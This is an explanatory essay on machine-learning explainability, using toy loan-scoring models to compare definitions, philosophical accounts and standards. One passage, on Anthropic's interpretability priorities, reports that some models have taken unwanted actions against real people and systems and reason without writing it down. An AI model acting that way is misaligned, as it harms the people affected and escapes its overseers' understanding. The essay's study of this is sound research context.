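# Explainability: how far a person can understand a machine-learning model, and the limits of explanation and audit tools

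## What there is to explain in a machine-learning model

Explainability is most commonly defined as how well a person understands a machine-learning model or the cause of its output. It matters because banks, hospitals, courts and police forces use these models in decisions about people, and many of the models are too large for anyone to follow. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) build tools that produce explanations, and they study whether the explanations help.

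### Models, features, weights and training

A model is a function: it turns an input into an output. The input to a lender's model might be a few numbers about an applicant, such as income and debt, and the output a score. These input numbers are the model's features. A weight is a number inside the model that sets how strongly one quantity affects another. Here are two small models that a lender might use:

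- Model A: score = 2 × income − debt − 4
- Model B: score = 2 × income − debt − area − 3

Under either model, the lender approves the loan when the score is above 0. Income and debt are in arbitrary units, and area is a numerical index of where the applicant lives. In model A, the weight on income is 2 and the weight on debt is −1. The constant −4 shifts every score by the same amount.

The average applicant has income 3, debt 1 and area 1. Model A gives 6 − 1 − 4 = 1 and model B gives 6 − 1 − 1 − 3 = 1, so the lender approves the loan under either model. An applicant with income 2, debt 2 and area 1 scores −2 under both, and the lender refuses. The two models agree on everyone whose area index is 1, because B's score is always A's score plus 1 minus area. For any other area index, the scores differ. Someone with average income and debt who lives in an area with index 3 scores 1 under A and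 gets the loan, but scores −1 under B and does not.

A person could write either formula by hand. In machine learning, an algorithm finds the weights from examples, and this process is training. Suppose the lender has records of past borrowers and whether each one repaid. The algorithm starts with arbitrary weights, scores the past borrowers and measures how wrong the scores are. For each weight it works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the total error, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

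new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

It repeats this many times. The weight on income is 2 because the error stopped falling at that value, not because anyone at the lender chose it.

### Why reading every weight is not enough

A deep neural network is a model of the same kind, with many layers of simple units between input and output. Engineers call the units neurons because they loosely resemble those in the brain. The *International AI Safety Report*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of image recognition, where the first layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects (*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)). Confusingly, researchers call these internal patterns features too. The lender chose income as a feature, but nobody specified the edge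 detector, which developed during training.

Each unit's arithmetic is easy. A typical unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on the total if it is positive or zero otherwise. Such a unit might compute income minus debt. For the average applicant it gives 2, and raising income by 1 makes that 3. For someone with income 1 and debt 3 it gives 0, and raising income by 1 leaves it at 0. The weight on income is 1 for both applicants, but the extra income changes the output only for the first.

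In model A, the weight of 2 fully describes the effect of income for every applicant, but the effect of a weight in a network depends on how the other units respond to the particular input. Those units feed further units, layer after layer.

General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, are also very large, with billions or trillions of weights. Someone reading one weight a second would need almost 32 years to get through a billion. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these models spread information across many neurons, which makes it hard to isolate the part responsible for a given behaviour, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output.

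Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, compares understanding a machine-learning model with understanding a worm's nervous system. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since the 1980s, and they still argue about what it does and why. The analogy is loose, and it understates the advantage of people who study artificial networks, who know the exact strength of every connection and can rerun the network as often as they like with any part altered. But it shows that people can have a full parts list without understanding the mechanism, even at a tiny scale.

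### One output, the whole model, or its training

A person who asks "Why did the model do that?" may want any of three different things explained, and an explanation of one may not help with the others.

The refused applicant probably wants an explanation of one output, which researchers call a local explanation. For model A, this explanation is short: income added 4, debt subtracted 2 and the constant subtracted 4, so the total was −2, which is not above 0.

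A regulator who wants to know whether the lender penalises people for where they live needs a global explanation, which describes the model's overall behaviour. The regulator can't learn this from the refused applicant's score, because it is −2 under both model A and model B. To tell which model the lender uses, the regulator would have to see the formula or compare applicants from different areas.

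The third object is the training that produced the model. Suppose the regulator has found model B and asks why the weight on area is −1. Perhaps past borrowers from high-index areas defaulted more often. Or perhaps loan officers used to turn away applicants from those areas, and somebody entered the refusals in the training records as bad loans. The formula would be the same in both cases, so the regulator can't tell from it which explanation is right. Finding out would require examining the records and how the lender prepared them.

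Researchers study some of these objects more than others. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 18% dealt with feature attribution, which scores each input feature's contribution to an output, or the related heat maps for images. Another 19% dealt with mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations. Only 2% dealt with data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to particular training examples.

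These figures are rough. A language model did the classifying, and it agreed with the researchers' reading on 88% of a sample of 25 answers. The survey also selected papers whose abstracts used words such as "explainable" and "interpretable", so it will have missed papers that study training data without using those words. Still, the gap is wide enough that I would be surprised if better counting closed it.

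### Secrecy and complexity

A model can be a black box to someone because it is secret or because it is too complex to follow. If a lender refuses an applicant using one line of arithmetic that it keeps secret, publishing that line would let the applicant follow the decision. If the lender uses a deep network instead, publishing every weight would hardly help the applicant.

In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Burrell drew this distinction for systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring, separating deliberate corporate or state secrecy from opacity caused by the nature and scale of machine-learning algorithms. She also named a third form of opacity, technical illiteracy. For example, a reader who doesn't know algebra cannot follow model A even when it is printed out.

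The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also separates the two problems. It treats unexplained outputs as a gap in scientific understanding and developers' undisclosed knowledge as an information asymmetry. This undisclosed knowledge includes their training data, the safety problems they met during development and the results of their internal tests. Closing the scientific gap would not make developers disclose more, and full disclosure would not close the gap, because outsiders would get the same weights that developers already struggle to understand.

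People often face both problems at once. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) describes a public body, such as a police force, that builds on a company's model through an API, an interface that accepts requests and returns answers. The force cannot see the model's internals. Even if it could, it would find hundreds of billions of weights, which the paper calls "fundamentally beyond the reach" of the techniques that made narrower systems partly transparent.

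That last claim is contestable. Henry was responding to a claim on a conference slide that AIs are black boxes and that no one fully understands them. He agrees that no one fully understands them but denies that they are black boxes, because anyone who holds the weights can read a model's internal state layer by layer. In his view, the science of interpreting that state is still young. The disagreement is partly about words, since "black box" on the slide covered both hidden and poorly understood internals, while Henry uses it only for hidden ones. The distinction still matters in practice because a law can require a company to open its files but can't ensure that anyone will understand them.

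### Who asks, and what they want to know

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues argued in *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without specifying to whom. They sorted the people around a system into six roles, using a loan application as one example.

The developers want to improve the model, so they look for errors and their sources. There are two kinds of users. The customer-facing clerk who enters the data and passes on the result needs to know that the inputs were right and what to tell an applicant who asks. The clerk's seniors, who decided how the lender would act on a score, want to know whether the resulting decisions are good.

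The affected person wants to know why the lender refused, and how to challenge the decision or get a different one next time. An auditor, who might work for a financial regulator or an ombudsman, wants to know whether the system complies with the rules, which usually means looking at many decisions. Tomsett and colleagues add a third group, the past borrowers whose records were used to train the model. They may ask the lender to delete their data and find that the model does not change, because a neural network's weights stay the same until somebody retrains it.

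These wishes can conflict. An applicant who has seen model A knows that overstating income by slightly more than 1 would turn the refusal into an approval. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may worry about this kind of gaming, so the lender may have reason to withhold the explanation that best serves the applicant.

Some evidence of whose questions get the most attention comes from Moshkovitz and colleagues, who asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used an explainability method. The goals they gave included understanding patterns in data (20 people), enhancing trust (20) and debugging (18). Only three mentioned compliance with regulations. The sample is small and consists of people who work with the tools; refused applicants would presumably give different answers.

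### From printed rules to networks that nobody designed in detail

Early AI programs had much less of this problem. MYCIN, a research system from the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, worked from rules that people had written by hand, and it could list the ones it had used to reach a diagnosis. By the 1990s researchers were trying to extract comparable rules from trained neural networks, which had no explicit rules to list. In the 2010s deep learning spread through image recognition and language processing, while public concern about racial bias in criminal sentencing and credit decisions increased the demand for transparency. The transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models, was introduced in 2017.

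Developers now say openly that they do not fully understand what they have built. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Behind the Curtain* that every leading AI company has a team assigned to work out what its models are doing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told them that developers are "sort of growing" a model and cannot design specific behaviours as they would in traditional software.

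Developers choose a model's architecture and training procedure and store the value of every weight, so they know all three. But they mostly don't know how the model gets from a given input to a given output. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include researchers at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, write that the field lacks a fundamental understanding of why models produce their outputs and what makes them go wrong.

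Two of the teams best placed to provide that understanding have adopted more modest goals for now. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they were moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks and towards problems they could tackle directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to explain fully how neural networks work. His reasons are mostly about urgency, and he does not call the original aim impossible. Models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and some have taken unwanted actions against real people and systems, so the team puts more effort into finding out why a model did a particular thing.

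## Explainability as a degree of human understanding

Researchers who treat explainability as a matter of human understanding mostly use one of two definitions. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) defines interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision" and uses "explainability" as a synonym. Miller credits this definition to Biran and Cotton's *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (2017). The other definition, as worded in Molnar's textbook chapter *Interpretability*, is "the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result". Molnar credits the idea to Kim, Khanna and Koyejo's *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (2016).

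Writers change the definition's wording as they repeat it. Molnar quotes Miller with "human" in place of "observer" and does not mention Biran and Cotton. Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* requires that the person understand "the full set of causes" of an output, or that a "well-informed person" be able to predict it. Counting only well-informed people makes a model look more interpretable. Requiring the "full set of causes" makes it look less interpretable, and nobody may be able to meet that standard. Heck (2026) argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that causal explanations are always incomplete, because a complete one would require knowing every variable and condition in the system. A complete list does exist for the arithmetic inside a model, but the causes of a refused loan also include the past borrowers' records and whatever led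 the lender to set the cutoff at 0.

### What the definitions leave open

Neither definition specifies who should understand the system. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) instead defines explainability as reasoning about information on a system, in light of background knowledge and a context, that produces understanding in a selected group. Tomsett and colleagues similarly wanted anyone asking whether a system is interpretable to specify to whom.

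The cause definition also depends on what a cause is, and Miller lists several rival accounts. On a counterfactual account, something caused an event if the event would not have happened without it. On a probabilistic account, a cause is something that makes the event more likely. Under model A (score = 2 × income − debt − 4), the lender refuses the applicant with income 2 and debt 2. If he had no debt, the lender would still refuse him, because his score would be 4 − 0 − 4 = 0 and approval requires a score above 0. So his debt did not cause the refusal on the counterfactual account. It did on the probabilistic account, because other things being equal, a larger share of applicants with debt 2 are refused than of applicants with no debt.

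In the prediction definition, "result" could mean the score or only the decision, and the decision is much easier to predict.

Both definitions allow for degrees of understanding, but neither provides a scale. Suppose the lender uses model B, which also subtracts the area index, and nine applicants in ten live in areas with index 1. A clerk who wrongly believes that the lender uses model A will predict at least 90% of decisions correctly, since the two models give the same decision for everyone in those areas. Her colleague knows that area counts against applicants but not by how much, and he predicts 80% correctly. The clerk understands the model better by the prediction definition, but the colleague arguably understands it better by the cause definition, because he knows about a cause that she has missed. Molnar calls one model more interpretable than another if its decisions are easier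 for a human to comprehend, but models can be ranked this way only after somebody has chosen the human and the decisions.

### Why this rather than that

Miller's main contribution was to bring what philosophy, psychology and cognitive science already knew about explanation into explainable AI, through a survey of more than 250 publications. He complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. One of his main findings is that people ask contrastive questions. They want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even when they mention only the thing that happened. Miller follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling what happened the fact and the alternative the foil.

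The refused applicant's "Why?" could have at least three foils, and each needs a different answer under model A:

- Why did the lender refuse me rather than approve me? With debt of 2, an income above 3 would have been enough.
- Why did it refuse me when it approved my neighbour, who has income 3 and debt 1? The neighbour's score is 3 points higher. Income accounts for 2 of the points and debt for 1.
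- Why did it refuse me this year when it approved me last year? Last year his income was 4 and his debt was the same, so the answer is that his income fell.

The last answer leaves out debt, which illustrates Miller's second finding, that people select among causes. They rarely expect the complete cause of an event and are usually satisfied with one or two causes that fit their question. Contrast makes the selection easier, because the explainer only has to find what differs between the fact and the foil. Miller's example is a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. To explain why it labelled a picture a beetle rather than a spider, it's enough to mention the six legs, without mentioning the wings.

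In practice, people often leave the foil unstated, so the developer has to ask what it is or guess. Treating every "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not P?" doesn't solve this, because Lipton showed that a full answer to that question has to include all the causes of P.

Some philosophers dispute that explanation is always contrastive. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber reject the idea that every plain question has a hidden foil. They think people often ask such questions because they are curious how a fact fits into the world, and that the answer should then trace an unbroken chain of causes. In *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter cite Ruben, who doubts that causal explanations must be contrastive and argues that traditional theories could handle the contrast anyway. Mittelstadt and his colleagues still think contrastive explanations deserve attention,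 because explaining one case is simpler than explaining a whole model. That seems right however the philosophical dispute is resolved.

However, a selective explanation can omit important facts about the model. Suppose the lender uses model B, and the refused applicant and his neighbour both live in an area with index 1. A correct answer to "Why me and not my neighbour?" mentions income and debt but omits area, because area lowered both scores equally. This is a good explanation for the applicant, but a regulator could read a thousand such comparisons between neighbours and never learn that the lender penalises people for where they live.

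### Four cases that test the definitions

A clerk has worked at the lender for twenty years and remembers thousands of decisions. She predicts the decision on each new application by recalling a similar one, and she is almost always right. She has never seen the formula and can't say why the lender refuses anyone. The model is therefore highly explainable to her by the prediction definition but hardly explainable by the cause definition. If all her applicants came from areas with index 1, she would do equally well whether the lender used model A or model B, and her record wouldn't show how well she'd predict decisions for applicants from elsewhere. A test of prediction therefore measures how well a person can predict the model only for the kinds of cases in the test.

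An engineer might trace one refusal by a deep neural network to a group of units that respond to low income combined with high debt, and find that switching those units off turns the refusal into an approval. She then knows a cause of the decision, but she can't predict the next applicant's result, because it also depends on thousands of other units and she can't do that arithmetic in her head. She has some understanding of the model under the cause definition but none under the prediction definition. She could work out the result by hand, given enough years, so "can predict" needs a time limit, which neither definition includes.

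A false explanation may satisfy its reader. Suppose the lender uses model B, and an applicant with income 3, debt 1 and area index 3 scores −1. The lender convinces him that it refused him because his debt was too high. In fact, he would have scored 0 with no debt, and the lender would still have refused him. It would have approved him with the same debt if his area index had been 1. If "understand" implies being right, as it normally does, he does not understand the cause. But a researcher who measured understanding by asking him whether he understood would record a success. A test based on the prediction definition works better here, provided that it asks him what would happen if he paid off the debt. Such a test can still miss a false explanation, because the clerk who wrongly believed in model A was right about every applicant from an area with index 1.

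Miller points out that an explainer who wants to win a person's trust may do better with a less likely but convincing explanation than with the true cause. A lender, for example, may just want an applicant to accept a decision that the applicant wants to understand.

In the last case, an accountant and a reader who doesn't know algebra both read model A. The accountant can name the causes of any decision and predict the next one, but the other reader can do neither. The formula is therefore more explainable to the accountant under both definitions. More detail may not help the other reader. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study in which only machine-learning experts gained a better understanding of the learning process.

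### Feeling that one understands

People tend to overestimate how well they understand a mechanism. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the experiment by Rozenblit and Keil that introduced it. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these items, they wrote a step-by-step account of how the item works, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They also rated their understanding again, and the ratings were lower after they had tried to explain the mechanism than before.

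This may reflect a general fault in how people rate themselves. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* raises the issue for a related finding, the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which non-experts overestimate their skills. Part of that effect is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one, though researchers disagree about how much. Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. A general tendency to rate oneself too highly would not by itself produce that difference, which gives some reason to think that their finding has another cause as well.

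*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* offers a possible reason: people may confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it. Similarly, an applicant who knows which documents the lender wants, and roughly what income it expects, may feel he understands the lender's model.

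The illusion also occurs with explanations of AI systems. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) cites a study in which people consistently lowered their ratings of their own understanding after researchers asked them to apply it. It also cites a finding that explanations exposing a model's workings improved people's actual understanding without significantly changing how well they felt they understood. Another survey, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), reports that novices gain less from explanations than experts do and are more likely to be satisfied without good reason.

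An explanation can mislead people by what it leaves out. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), the explanations people found easiest were those whose stated information they understood well and whose unstated information they understood badly. A refused applicant who reads "income added 4, debt subtracted 2" might conclude that the model ignores area, though the explanation covers only one score and lists only some of the terms. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes drawing unsupported conclusions about a whole model from an explanation of one decision as a common misreading.

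### Krishnan's case against the concept

With so much left open, one might ask whether the concept is worth keeping. Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), challenges the widespread view that machine learning has a black box problem at all. Her argument has two parts. The first is about meaning:

1. "Interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms.
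2. Without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can judge whether a technical property, such as having few weights, is a correct formal definition of it.
3. So the concept is hard to use in solving the problems that made people call for interpretability.

The second is about purpose:

4. In many cases, people want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination.
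5. They can pursue those ends in ways that involve nothing like an interpretation of the algorithm.
6. So when people describe the problem as a lack of interpretability, they mistake one possible solution for the problem and overlook the others.

The loan models show how step 5 could work. A regulator concerned about discrimination by area can submit two applications that differ only in the area index. If the lender approves one and refuses the other, as it might under model B, the regulator has shown that the lender's decisions depend on area, without having to see a formula or understand anything else about the model.

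The part about meaning is easier to resist, because many useful concepts are imprecise. The four cases above do support step 1, since the two leading definitions lead to opposite conclusions about the same people. But doctors have no agreed scale for "healthy", and they can still say exactly what they mean by it when a treatment depends on it. Researchers could be equally exact by stating the reader, the task and the range of cases. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, responds to such worries with a unified account, in which a system is interpretable when the people it concerns can understand it, and explainable when it comes with an explanation that puts them in a position to understand why it made a decision. Much of the difficulty then lies in defining "understand", but philosophers of science have written a good deal about that.

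Krishnan's point about purpose is harder to answer, but there are two replies. First, understanding is sometimes part of what people want. For example, an applicant who wants to contest a refusal has to know what to contest. Second, the regulator's test worked because she already suspected that the lender was using area. If the lender had used a feature she hadn't thought of, she would not have known to vary it, but she could have found it by looking at the formula. Neither reply shows that interpretability is always necessary, and Krishnan does not claim that it is never useful.

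In *Justifiability and AI* (2026), Savulescu, Babic and Cohen defend a related position. They propose that developers and users pursue justifiability, and they distinguish motivating reasons, which led to a decision, from normative reasons, which count in favour of it. A lender might justify refusing a loan by showing that applicants with similar incomes and debts seldom repay. But a good normative reason can exist alongside a bad motivating one. If the lender refused an applicant because of where he lived, a sound argument about his debts does not answer his complaint.

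### Explaining a network that nobody understands

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, think the confusion about explainability comes from conflating explanation, understanding and interpretation. They argue that once we distinguish these concepts, a deep neural network is already explainable, however complex it is.

Erasmus and colleagues start from the standard theories of explanation in the philosophy of science. In the oldest, the deductive-nomological model, people explain an event by deducing it from facts and at least one law or law-like statement. For example, the presence of a magnet and the law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals together explain why a steel ball rolled across a table. If a result follows from a law and some facts, it also follows from those facts and a long list of more detailed laws that together imply the original law. The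 longer version is harder to follow, but it is still an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues argue that the same holds for three other theories, which explain events by statistical laws, causal processes or mechanisms. In each case, added complexity can make an explanation worse, but it remains an explanation.

Erasmus and colleagues give the example of an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast density. To explain why it classified one image as dense, one would list the image's numerical values, every connection and weight in the network, and the rule that the system picks the most probable class. The classification follows deductively from that list. Nobody could understand the whole list, but Erasmus and colleagues still count it as an explanation.

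Some recent philosophical accounts hold that understanding requires both an explanation and a further relation between the explanation and a person, which philosophers describe with words such as "grasping". That relation depends on the person's knowledge and abilities, so complexity can destroy it. It follows that people must be able to explain something to understand it, but being able to explain it isn't enough.

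Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that a particular user finds more understandable. An explanation is interpretable if somebody can do this, so a network can have a complete explanation and still be uninterpretable to the people who use it. One method is to explain the network's behaviour for only some inputs. If a network has learned to output the absolute value of a number, its behaviour is |x|, but for positive inputs the simpler rule "the output is x" is exactly right. Another method is to approximate the network f with a simpler function g whose outputs are close to it, for instance by keeping the total of (f(x) − g(x))² small. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, can approximate a network as closely as anyone likes, but a close match to a useful network tends to need a very large tree, which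 is no easier to understand than the network.

The main objection comes from philosophers who hold that an explanation has to suit its audience, so a list of millions of weights explains nothing to a patient. Erasmus and colleagues reply that one can choose a type of explanation to fit the occasion without making the audience part of what an explanation is, and that keeping the concepts separate shows what the problem with complex networks is. They admit that their view counts many bad explanations as explanations. For example, an account of why salt dissolves is still an explanation if it includes an irrelevant remark about a spell cast on the salt, provided the rest of the deduction is sound.

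Miller would not accept the list of weights as an explanation either. He separates identifying causes from explaining them, and says that showing someone a chain of causes does not necessarily explain anything to them. Both sides agree that the patient doesn't understand the list, so much of the dispute is about what "explanation" means. The definition can matter, because if a law gave patients a right to "an explanation" and a court read the word as Erasmus and colleagues do, a hospital could comply by handing over a file of weights.

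They find Krishnan's claim that there are other solutions compelling, but they deny that it is a reason to stop defining interpretability, particularly when people keep confusing it with other things.

### False explanations that still give understanding

Many tools explain a complex model by building a simpler one that imitates it. The simpler model computes its results in a very different way and sometimes gives different results, so it is unclear how it can reveal why the original did anything. Fleisher calls this the rationalization objection. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin says that such explanations "must be wrong" and argues for using interpretable models instead.

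Fleisher answers that scientists use false models all the time. A physicist can treat gas molecules as points that exert no force on one another, which is untrue, and still explain why heating a sealed container raises the pressure. Philosophers call such a deliberate distortion an idealisation. Fleisher argues that if idealised models can give genuine understanding of gases, they can also give it of neural networks, even without matching the original perfectly.

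This shows that a false explanation can help, but not that a particular one does. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) also starts from the fact that idealisations are common in science, and sets out to separate them from deceptive "explanations". The loan models show why we need this distinction. Suppose the lender uses model B and publishes model A as a simplified account of it. An applicant in an area with index 1 who wants to know what income she needs will get the right answer from model A with less arithmetic, so for her it is a good idealisation. A regulator who wants to know whether the lender penalises people for where they live will get a false answer from model A, because it doesn't include area.

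Some philosophers also think that all the understanding a model provides comes from its true parts, and that the false parts only make it convenient. Fleisher's conclusion could still hold, since a simplified model might contain enough truth to be useful, but the reader would have to know which parts were true. A physicist knows that the simple gas model breaks down at high pressure, but an applicant who receives model A cannot know that it breaks down outside areas with index 1 unless the lender tells her.

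Fleisher (2023) has since used idealisation to address another complaint, that different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same model. Scientists sometimes use conflicting idealisations of one thing for different purposes, and they know which purpose each one serves because they chose that purpose. But a refused applicant given two conflicting explanations would need to find out whether they answer different questions or one is wrong.

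## Rival ways of separating interpretability from explainability

Miller treats "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. Many other researchers separate them but disagree on how, and what some call interpretability others call explainability. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language-processing systems. Seven said the words were interchangeable. Ten said explainability concerns a model's outputs, and ten said interpretability concerns its inner workings. At least two people must therefore have called the words interchangeable and still given explainability its own meaning. The sample is small, and most of the 94 people the researchers contacted did not take part, so the proportions are rough.

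### The main usages

Rudin uses "interpretable" and "explainable" for two ways of making a model understandable. Broniatowski (2021) quotes her definitions in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. An interpretable model has a form constrained so that it is useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the subject. A lender might require, for example, that a higher income never lowers a score. Explainable machine learning means building a second model afterwards to explain a black box. In this usage, model A (score = 2 × income − debt − 4) is interpretable, while a deep network paired with a simpler model that imitates it is explainable but not interpretable.

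The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes the two terms differently in its voluntary framework for managing AI risk. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from that framework, relates explainability to the mechanisms by which a system operates, or "how" it made a decision. Interpretability is about what the output means given what the system is for, or "why" it made that decision. NIST is revising the framework, so these definitions may change.

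Broniatowski's report, published by NIST, bases the distinction on psychology. He argues that people mostly decide from a simple gist, while engineers need the detailed mechanism to fix a fault. For example, when a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the software detected irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

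"How" and "why" are hard to separate, though, because describing a mechanism often answers a "why" question. The applicant with income 2 and debt 2 might ask why the lender refused him. If the lender replies that he needed an income above 3 with that much debt, it has told him both something about the mechanism and what the result means for him.

Other researchers use "interpretability" for the study of a model's internals. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way when discussing mechanistic interpretability. This research fits NIST's definition of explainability because it deals with mechanisms. Under Rudin's definitions, it is closer to post hoc explanation, because the researchers start from a trained network that nobody can read. Moshkovitz and colleagues also list it among post hoc methods.

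In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, the physicists Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) say that interpretability is about a model's structure and explainability is about its scientific content. Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable with a different gravitational constant, because its form would be the same. Explaining a model, in their sense, requires connecting its parts to knowledge of the subject. For model A, that would mean connecting the weight of 2 on income to what economists know about why people repay loans. Gambhir and colleagues conclude that, in general, a model must be at least partly interpretable to be explainable. In Rudin's usage, models that are explainable but not interpretable are common, since any black box with an explanation attached is one.

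The international standards bodies ISO and IEC chose not to separate explainability from interpretability. Their technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (ISO, 2025) defines explainability as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour", and acknowledges that some people call this interpretability. It reserves "intrinsic interpretability" for a model whose structure or content shows its decision process intelligibly, which is usually not true of a model with millions of parameters. It also divides black boxes into closed boxes, from which one can obtain only outputs, and opaque boxes, which lack intrinsic interpretability, a division close to the distinction between secrecy and complexity.

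Under ISO's definition, a reason for a decision can be either a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, or a justification, which is information sufficient to choose that decision whether or not the system used it. These resemble the motivating and normative reasons that Savulescu and colleagues distinguish, but ISO counts either one as an explanation once somebody has put it in words that people understand. So if a lender refused an applicant because of where he lived, a sound argument for refusing him because of his debts could still count as an explanation. The specification also allows an explanation for end users to favour comprehension over faithfulness to a system's inner workings. A claim that a system is explainable could therefore meet the ISO definition and still mislead a reader who takes "explainable" to mean that people can find out what caused a decision.

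| Usage | Interpretability | Explainability | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | How well a person understands the cause of a decision | The same | Miller |
| Readable model or later account | A person can understand the model by reading it | Somebody builds a second model to explain a black box | Rudin |
| "Why" or "how" | What an output means in context | What mechanism produced the output | NIST, Broniatowski |
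| Internals or outputs | How the model works inside | Why the model gave an output | Most interviewees of Dhaini and colleagues |
| Structure or subject knowledge | How the model's form turns inputs into outputs | How its parts relate to knowledge of the field | Gambhir and colleagues |
| One umbrella term | "Intrinsic" interpretability: the model's structure is intelligible | An audience can comprehend the reasons for behaviour, by any method | ISO |

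### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Even people who agree that an interpretable model is one that a person can read may disagree about which models qualify. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. He divided transparency, the understanding of how a model works, into three kinds:

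- **Simulatability:** a person can contemplate the whole model at once, or at least step through every calculation behind an output in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it will reach a unique solution.

Model A has the first two, because a person can work out a score in seconds and each weight shows how much a feature counts. A linear model with 10,000 features has the same form, but working out one score takes up to 10,000 multiplications, or almost 28 hours at ten seconds each. The work can be much less if most of the inputs are zero. For example, if the features are counts of 10,000 different words, a 50-word email needs at most 50 multiplications, or about eight minutes. A person could then check one output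 but still couldn't hold the whole model in mind.

The large linear model is decomposable only if its features mean something to the reader. "Late payments in the past year" is clear, but a column that an engineer made by combining 40 others may not be. Even a weight on a familiar feature can mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk can give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether it also includes features such as old age. Old people may be both more likely to get vaccinated and more at risk, so a model that omits age can make vaccination look dangerous.

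Lipton credits linear models with algorithmic transparency on the grounds that training provably converges to a unique solution, but the solution is unique only under some conditions. Suppose the lender accidentally records income twice, in columns x₁ and x₂ that are identical for every past borrower. The terms 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and 5x₁ − 3x₂ then all give the same scores, as does any pair of weights that add up to 2. Someone who read the weight of −3 would think that the model penalised income. Even without duplicate columns, the data cannot determine all the weights if the lender has 10,000 features and fewer than 10,000 past borrowers. Engineers often solve this by adding a small penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which makes the solution unique. In the income example, the penalty favours x₁ + x₂, since 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0² or 5² + 3².

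A decision tree in which every path has 20 questions, such as "Is debt above 2?", has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, end points and about as many questions. No one could grasp the whole tree at once, but a clerk could follow one applicant through it by answering 20 questions. Lipton notes that simulatability may therefore have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and one on the work needed to produce a single output. Each question is easy to read, so the tree is decomposable in a sense, though the role of the twentieth question depends on the 19 answers before it. The usual training method is also easy to describe. It picks the question that best separates the past borrowers, then repeats this for each resulting group, but this does not guarantee the best tree.

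Now take a neural network with two hidden units:

- u = income − debt, or 0 if that is negative
- v = debt − 2, or 0 if that is negative
- score = 2u − v − 1

The average applicant, with income 3 and debt 1, scores 4 − 0 − 1 = 3 and gets the loan. The applicant with income 2 and debt 2 scores −1 and is refused. The network has nine adjustable numbers, counting those set to zero, and anyone who can follow model A can calculate the network's output. The network is also decomposable, because u is the amount by which income exceeds debt and v is the amount of debt above 2. But I chose those numbers by hand. Training would more likely produce a unit such as 0.7 × income − 1.3 × debt + 0.4, for which nobody has a word. The solution would also not be unique. Swapping the two units gives a different list of weights with the same outputs, and training from different starting weights may produce networks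 that behave differently.

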